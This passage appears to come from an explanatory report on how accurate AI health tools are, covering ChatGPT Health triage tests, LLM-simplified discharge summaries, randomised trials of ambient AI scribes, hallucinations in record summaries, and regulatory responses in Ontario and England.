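The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This figure covers only two illnesses, which the researchers call evolving emergencies because the danger lies in where the illness is heading:

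| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 13 of 16 under-triaged | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The error rate across all six illnesses was 33 in 192, or 17%, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health was reliable on emergencies with unmistakable signs but poor on the asthma emergency, which looked mild. Anna's swollen lips would belong with the severe allergic reactions, for which it always recommended hospital care.

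It also made the opposite error, telling 64.8% of the patients who could safely stay at home that they should see a doctor. This is less dangerous, but it wastes appointments.

In the ketoacidosis cases, ChatGPT Health often named the disease correctly but still chose C. It wrote in one answer that the patient's potassium was fine, and in another that the patient could keep sips of fluid down. All five errors on this illness came when the message included test results, so reassuring numbers may have outweighed the dangerous ones. This is a concern because the service invites people to connect their records. Overall, though, test results improved accuracy. For patients who could stay at home, accuracy was 65.6% with test results and 4.7% without.

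The researchers also tested conversations about suicide, in which ChatGPT Health can display a message directing the user to crisis support. For one patient who described a specific method, it displayed the message in all 16 conversations without test results and in none of the 16 that included them. It never displayed the message for four of the seven suicidal patients.

The study found no significant effect of race or sex on under-triage, but the test was too small to rule out a large one. By the study's estimate, the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for White patients.

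### OpenAI's reply, and a change of format

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios", because health conversations do not usually unfold that way. Her objection has some merit, since the test message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

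Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much such rules matter. They did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they ran 30 of the original scenarios, each in both versions, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results depended heavily on the format:

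| Message | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 20.8% |

Some of the extra errors in free text may come from the scoring, since two language models converted each answer to a letter. A typical answer to the ketoacidosis message advised the patient to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The models scored this as C, as they did every under-triaged answer to the rewritten messages. A physician on the team reviewed two of these answers and considered both safe. The physician also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed an emergency department.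 Ramaswamy and colleagues had based the emergency label on clinical guidelines, and three physicians had agreed on it.

The same change of format can have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma scenario, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers but chose the matching letter only 4 times in 25. They conclude that a percentage from one format is a poor guide to how often a chatbot would mislead a patient. They also acknowledge that the model generated a new answer for each format, so their test cannot fully separate worse advice from harsher scoring.

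About 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A clinician on the telephone might work the same way, but this approach can get no credit in a test that allows only one message. A conditional answer is safe only if the patient follows it. The patient may have to own a ketone meter, use it, read the number correctly and act on it, and participants in the British experiment often failed to use much simpler advice. Both triage studies measured whether the answers were correct but did not give them to patients, so they cannot show whether "go if your ketones are high" protects people better or worse than "go now".

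OpenAI has changed the product since the January test. In June 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performed about as well as the company's strongest models on its own health evaluations. On 23 July, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the health service for users across the United States. The January test used a version of GPT-5 mini, so its error rates probably do not apply to what people use today.

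Newer models still make this kind of error. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers and judged urgency best, but all three judged some cases less urgent than they were and missed some warning signs, mostly in acute and high-risk cases.

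### Discharge summaries in plain language

Rewriting a record for a patient is easier than advising a stranger, because the facts are already on the page. Kumar and colleagues tested whether readers understood hospital discharge summaries that GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. Participants received four summaries, each about a common reason for admission. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a service that reviews medical research, readers felt they understood the plain versions better and also did better on questions about the content.

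A fluent text may leave a reader confident but wrong, so the objective gain is the more important result. The gains were larger among people with limited health literacy, who find it hard to obtain and use health information. That is encouraging, because ordinary discharge summaries serve them worst. The difference may also reflect the limits of the test, since a reader who already answers nearly every question correctly has little room to improve.

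The result is weaker because only 553 of the 1,039 people enrolled (53%) finished the study. If the plain versions raised scores by 10 points among those who finished but would have done nothing for those who left, the average gain for everyone would be about 5 points. The average gain could also be larger than the study found, because people who struggled with the medical language stood to gain most and may have given up first. The study also excluded people with cognitive impairment, who are common among hospital patients, and it tested understanding without tracking the decisions people made.

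### Errors that simplification adds

A plain-language summary can be easy to understand but wrong. In *Transforming Discharge Summaries Into Patient-Friendly Language & Format Using GPT-4*, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York used GPT-4 to rewrite the discharge summaries of 50 patients from June 2023. The average length fell from 1,520 words to 338. Physicians completed 100 reviews of the new versions, two for each patient. They gave the top mark for accuracy in 54 reviews and raised a safety concern in 18. Most concerns were about omissions, and a few were about statements GPT-4 had made up.

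Cutting more than three-quarters of the words from a discharge summary risks omitting something important. Much of the summary, such as long lists of normal results, is of no use to the patient, but the cuts can also remove the line about when to come back, and a patient who never saw the original has no way to notice that it is missing.

The usual measure of readability cannot detect either kind of error. The NYU researchers used the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, as Applied Clinical Trials (2024) reported, which estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

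grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

"Take one losartan tablet once a day" has seven words and ten syllables, which gives it a reading grade of 4.0. "Take one losartan tablet twice a day" also scores 4.0, but would double Anna's dose. Shortening a sentence can improve its score but make the sentence false. "Your old tablet probably caused your cough" is easier to read without "probably", but Anna would then have no reason to go back if the cough persisted on losartan.

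A comprehension test can also miss these errors if its questions come from the rewritten text, because a reader who repeats a wrong dose from that text would be marked correct. The questions therefore have to come from the original record, and someone has to check the rewritten text against that record separately.

NYU Langone has also completed a randomised trial comparing AI-written discharge instructions with the standard ones for patients leaving hospital. It is registered as *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Create Patient-Friendly Discharge Summaries*. Patients reading about their own illness have more reason to concentrate than volunteers reading about someone else's, but they are also more likely to be tired, unwell or frightened.

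## AI scribes in everyday use

Most audits of AI scribes used acted consultations. Clinics have since used the products with real patients long enough for researchers to have run randomised trials, and a patient watchdog in England has begun to collect complaints. The trials give fairly good estimates of how much time a scribe saves, but much less evidence on how often its notes are wrong, because they mostly rely on errors that clinicians happened to notice.

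### Time and burnout

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, another scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Doctors in the two scribe groups used the scribe in about 15,250 of their 48,349 visits, or just under a third.

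The main measure, taken from computer logs, was the time doctors spent writing each note. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds, so the scribe accounts for about 23 of the 41 seconds saved. Lukac and colleagues put the difference between the two groups at 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users did not save a significant amount of time.

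Doctors in both scribe groups reported improvements of about 7% on a burnout scale, although DAX users had hardly saved any time. Doctors may value a scribe for other reasons, such as not having to type while a patient is talking. But these doctors also knew which group they were in, and people who volunteer to try a new tool may rate their working lives more generously once they get it.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians received a scribe from the company Abridge in three waves, in random order. Clinicians who were still waiting served as the comparison group. The Wisconsin clinicians typically used the scribe for 71% of their notes, more than the UCLA doctors did. They saved about 22 minutes a day on documentation, according to Consultant360's *Ambient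 AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work exhaustion fell, but professional fulfilment did not improve significantly.

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 clinicians two scribes in random order. Clinicians were more satisfied with one product, which also saved them about three minutes more per day than the other. The trial measured satisfaction, burnout and time but not accuracy, so the product that did better could still be the less accurate one.

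In the largest study, which was not randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with about 6,800 who did not, at five American institutions. They measured how much each group's working time changed over the same period. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopting a scribe was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) notes that the researchers did not assess the quality of the notes.

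| Study | Clinicians | Time saved on notes | Evidence on the notes themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | 238 | Nabla 9.5%, DAX none | Doctors' survey answers |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 | 22 minutes a day | Scores for 7,966 notes, and a check of billing codes |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 160 | 3 minutes a day more with one product than the other | None |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 8,581 | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | None |

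Clinicians' estimates of the time they save can be much higher than the savings recorded in logs. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), the logs recorded an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, but most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The log figure came only from frequent users, who should have gained the most. Harvey and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have misjudged the saving. Clinicians' impressions are also the main evidence on errors in most of these studies.

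*Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) studied a scribe on wards at several hospitals. It compared documentation time, note quality, and the experience of clinicians and patients before and after the scribe was introduced, and concluded that the scribe reduces the burden of documentation. But the study had no comparison group, so it attributes every improvement over the period to the scribe. Doing the same in the UCLA trial would have nearly doubled Nabla's apparent time saving.

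### Why errors are hard to see in a working clinic

The UCLA doctors used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The averages were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. Both are consistent with the controlled audits, where omissions were usually the most common error and Fox and colleagues found many notes with an invented name or sex.

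An answer of "occasionally" does not translate into an error rate. A doctor who notices one bad draft a month and another who notices one every morning could both reasonably give it, and neither can count the errors they missed.

The UCLA trial recorded one mild safety event. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, 5.3% of drafts had an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, about 800 of the UCLA trial's roughly 15,250 scribe drafts would have had one. Doctors may have corrected nearly all of them. Some may also have stayed in the record without hurting anyone by the end of the two-month trial, or caused harm that nobody traced to the note.

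Suppose the scribe leaves Anna's penicillin allergy out of its draft. If her doctor notices and adds it, the signed note is correct and doesn't reveal the scribe's error. If the doctor doesn't notice, the signed note omits the allergy, and nothing in it shows that she mentioned one. In both cases, a researcher needs the recording to know what Anna said and the unedited draft to know what the scribe wrote. Many clinic studies lack that draft. The review *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* marks several clinic pilots in its table of studies as using notes that clinicians had already edited.

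The Wisconsin team scored 7,966 notes on a scale from 1 to 5. The notes averaged 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 4.99 for comprehensibility. Accuracy scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.93, so some notes must have scored well below 4. Under the team's monitoring plan, a language model applies the PDSQI-9, so a model probably gave these scores. That makes the thoroughness score in particular less reliable, because language models often fail to notice what a note leaves out.

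A separate check used professional coders as the standard. In a sample of 6,110 notes, the scribe's notes scored 6.87 out of 10 for agreement with the final billing diagnosis, compared with 5.94 for notes clinicians wrote themselves. This is good evidence that the scribe helps with billing, but a note that gives the wrong dose can still support the correct billing code.

Clinicians also like the notes more than the raters in Reddy and colleagues' blinded comparison did. The ten Wisconsin clinicians interviewed after the trial mentioned higher-quality notes as a benefit, perhaps because they were comparing the scribe's notes with their own hurried ones.

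Afshar and Baumann also warn that the vendor can change the scribe at any time without telling the hospital, so clinicians may be using a different version in week 15 than in week 2. The Wisconsin team therefore checks its usage figures over rolling two-week periods and investigates sudden changes. This could reveal an update that made clinicians slower, but an update that made the scribe omit allergies might not affect the usage figures.

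These gaps are typical. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies published between 2023 and 2026. Only four were randomised trials, and few formally checked the notes for accuracy. Those that did found substantial error rates, and omissions were a recurring problem. Researchers also rarely reported room noise or microphone position, although both affect the transcript. The reviewers propose a two-stage checklist, REDI-ADS. Developers would first bench-test a product using defined types of error. Health systems would then have to show that it works safely in their clinics and keep monitoring it.

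### How much clinicians change the drafts

A clinician reviews every draft, so the amount of editing may be an easy way to measure quality. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, clinicians typically changed 9% of the words and left 14.9% of drafts untouched. In the Australian outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, they accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs unchanged. Harvey and colleagues' clinicians reported that 83.7% of notes needed edits to less than a quarter of the text.

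These figures are encouraging only if the people who changed little had read the drafts carefully. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, where all the physicians used the same product, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Specialty explains some of this, since ear, nose and throat surgeons edited much more than family doctors. Much of the rest may be habit, since some doctors rewrite correct sentences in their own style and others sign whatever reads well.

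If serious errors were as common in unedited drafts as in edited ones, about 0.8% of all notes (14.9% of 5.3%) would have entered the record with a serious error and no edits. The true figure could be lower, because doctors are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is right. The estimate excludes drafts in which the doctor corrected something trivial but missed a serious error.

Absurd errors in a scribe's draft are much easier to spot than plausible ones, such as a wrong but ordinary drug dose. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a paper by Dutch cardiologists, describes a scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a line stating that the patient reported no fun. In another case, a patient described their cancer history to a cardiologist, and the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy.

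### Testing the signature

A better way to test the clinician's review is to keep both the draft and the signed version, find the errors in the draft, and see which remain after sign-off. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that did this with discharge documents in a children's emergency department. The model worked from written records instead of a conversation, so the researchers had a source to check the documents against.

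In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their documents either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts before signing.

| Error in the AI draft | Found in drafts | Removed by clinicians | Left in the signed document |
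|---|---|---|---|
| Statement the record did not support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The samples are small, but chance doesn't easily explain a gap this large. If the errors are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 61% to 93% for unsupported statements and 13% to 48% for abbreviations.

An unsupported statement probably stands out because the doctor doesn't remember writing anything like it. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be easier to miss because it appears where the doctor expects to see something. The "2/52" in Anna's note means two weeks, and "2/12" would mean two months. If a model wrote "blood test in two months", her doctor would see the expected blood test and might not check the timing.

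Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential, but with 58 AI drafts the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood both kinds of document equally well.

Clinicians edited four out of five drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors remained. An editing rate therefore doesn't show what they missed. Physicians reviewing drafted portal messages also missed some of the errors planted in them.

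Even obvious fabrications can reach a patient's record. Fortune (2025) examined an AI-written summary in an English patient's file that reported chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, with medicines and doses. The patient had none of these symptoms, and other records contradicted the rest. The summary gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". The software processed documents and was not a scribe, but the safeguard was the same.

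### Summaries inside the hospital record

Epic's record software also has a tool that summarises a patient's existing notes for the clinician. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in a group of seven hospitals (results described in Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time*, 2026). They collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. On average, a summary drew on 5.8% of the notes available for the patient.

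One detector splits each summary into single facts and checks each one. After being developed on 30 summaries, it agreed with physicians' judgements on 96.95% of 295 facts from five others. It then flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in the remaining 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven per summary.

Yesil Science treats every flagged fact as fabricated, which the evidence doesn't fully support. The detector disagreed with physicians on nine of 295 facts, or about 3%. If all its mistakes were false alarms, the true fabrication rate would be nearer 9%, and if all were misses, it would be nearer 15%. Five summaries are also a very small sample for validating a detector for seven hospitals.

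Even 9% is well above the rates clinicians found in their audits. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and Williams and colleagues found them in about 3% in emergency summaries. Some of the gap comes from the task, because those models worked from one transcript or one note, while Epic's tool has to find the relevant facts in a long record. Clinicians may also miss small discrepancies that a detector flags every time. Separating these causes would require clinicians to check a larger sample of the same summaries.

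The tool was also inconsistent. Of 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 37.9% had the same meaning, so a doctor who has checked one version cannot assume that the next one is correct. In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. That second figure seems high, given that a typical summary had several flagged facts.

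### Ontario's purchasing test

The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes before approving them for purchase. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed that test in May. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, sent every bidder the same two simulated recordings. The companies ran their own software and returned the notes, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations checked them. The auditors then went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 products that won approval:

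| Fault in the notes | Products, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or steps in the treatment plan | 9 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed key mental-health details in both recordings | 6 |

Every approved product made at least one of these errors. Some notes included referrals for therapy, blood tests, and a statement that the doctor had found no masses, none of which came up in the recordings.

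These are shares of products, so they look worse than shares of notes would. For mental health, if 17 products failed at least once and six of those failed twice, then 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%, had a gap. Fox and colleagues found an omission in 15.4% of notes, but under a strict standard and across many kinds of consultation. Ontario's evaluators used only two conversations, at least one of which must have centred on the patient's mental health. With so few recordings, a single drug name that is easy to mishear could also explain most of the 12 wrong drugs.

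The method may also have undercounted errors. The companies produced the notes unobserved, and the auditors point out that a company could have run the recordings several times or altered the results. The only safeguard was a signed statement that the notes were unedited.

The test also had little effect on who won. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points (4%), while a presence in Ontario counted for 159 (30%). Bidders needed 371 points, but there was no minimum score for accuracy, so a product that scored zero for accuracy could still have won approval. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, privacy, security and bias more weight.

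Ontario also didn't require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note. The auditors recommended requiring this, and Supply Ontario promised to look into whether it was feasible. A confirmation box would at least record who took responsibility, but the paediatric trial suggests that it would not stop the kind of errors that doctors miss when they read a note. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian policy research organisation, the Auditor General's office will check progress after two and five years.

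### Patients and regulators in England

In January 2026 NHS England urged clinicians to use scribes and published a list of 19 suppliers. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026) reports that suppliers self-certify that they meet clinical safety, technology and data protection standards. The evaluation behind the policy covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, list its main findings, which all concern time: 23.5% more direct interaction with patients, appointments 8.2% shorter, and two to three minutes saved per consultation.

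The list of suppliers makes some information easier to find, but clinicians still have few ways to check it. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a survey of 121 products done before the list existed, concludes that clinicians may struggle to verify which scribes are registered medical devices or meet NHS safety standards.

The legal status of AI scribes is confusing. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England's guidance of April 2025 told health services to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the national regulator. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the MHRA has not classified scribes as medical devices, and that 27 scribes are in use in England. Both can be true, because Class I is the lowest-risk class and manufacturers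 generally assign their own products to it. Registration therefore doesn't mean that the MHRA has measured how often a scribe makes mistakes.

The MHRA published guidance in August 2026, and a national commission on AI in healthcare was due to recommend further changes. According to Stanciuc, at the end of that month the rules that require testing for safety and effectiveness before use still did not cover scribes.

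Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, has collected errors that patients found. Stanciuc describes four:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no nerve damage of the kind seen in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told of a condition the test had ruled out.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to ask for a repeat prescription of migraine medicine.
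- A note recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

All four errors have close parallels in the audits. Reversed negatives made up 30% of the hallucinations that Asgari and colleagues found, and errors about medicines were the largest group in Fox and colleagues' audit. Only one of the four is an omission, although omissions are the most common error in most audits. Patients probably notice a false diagnosis more readily than a missing instruction, particularly if they have forgotten the instruction too.

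These cases show which errors get past clinicians but not how many do. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to respond, and on a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April. Of the 2,795 respondents who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% were not aware that a scribe was used. Some of them must have had an appointment where one was used without their knowledge, and would have blamed the doctor for any mistake in their notes.

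Patients also found errors in records made without scribes. Pharmacy Business reports that Healthwatch England had earlier found that 23% of adults had noticed inaccuracies or missing details in their medical records, and that 16% of those people had found wrong information about their medicines. In one of the 44 stories, a patient's clinic letter was more accurate than previous ones. Healthwatch England says it's unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. The controlled comparisons suggest that scribes make more, mostly because of omissions, but they tested far fewer products than the NHS uses.

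Patients may notice errors in a note that an auditor would miss, because they know what they meant to say. One person with a communication disability told Healthwatch England that the AI-generated notes did not reflect what they had intended to say. An auditor with a perfect transcript might have passed that note, because the transcript would contain the same misunderstanding. Healthwatch England wants clinics to tell patients about the scribe when they book and to give them someone to contact if they find a mistake.
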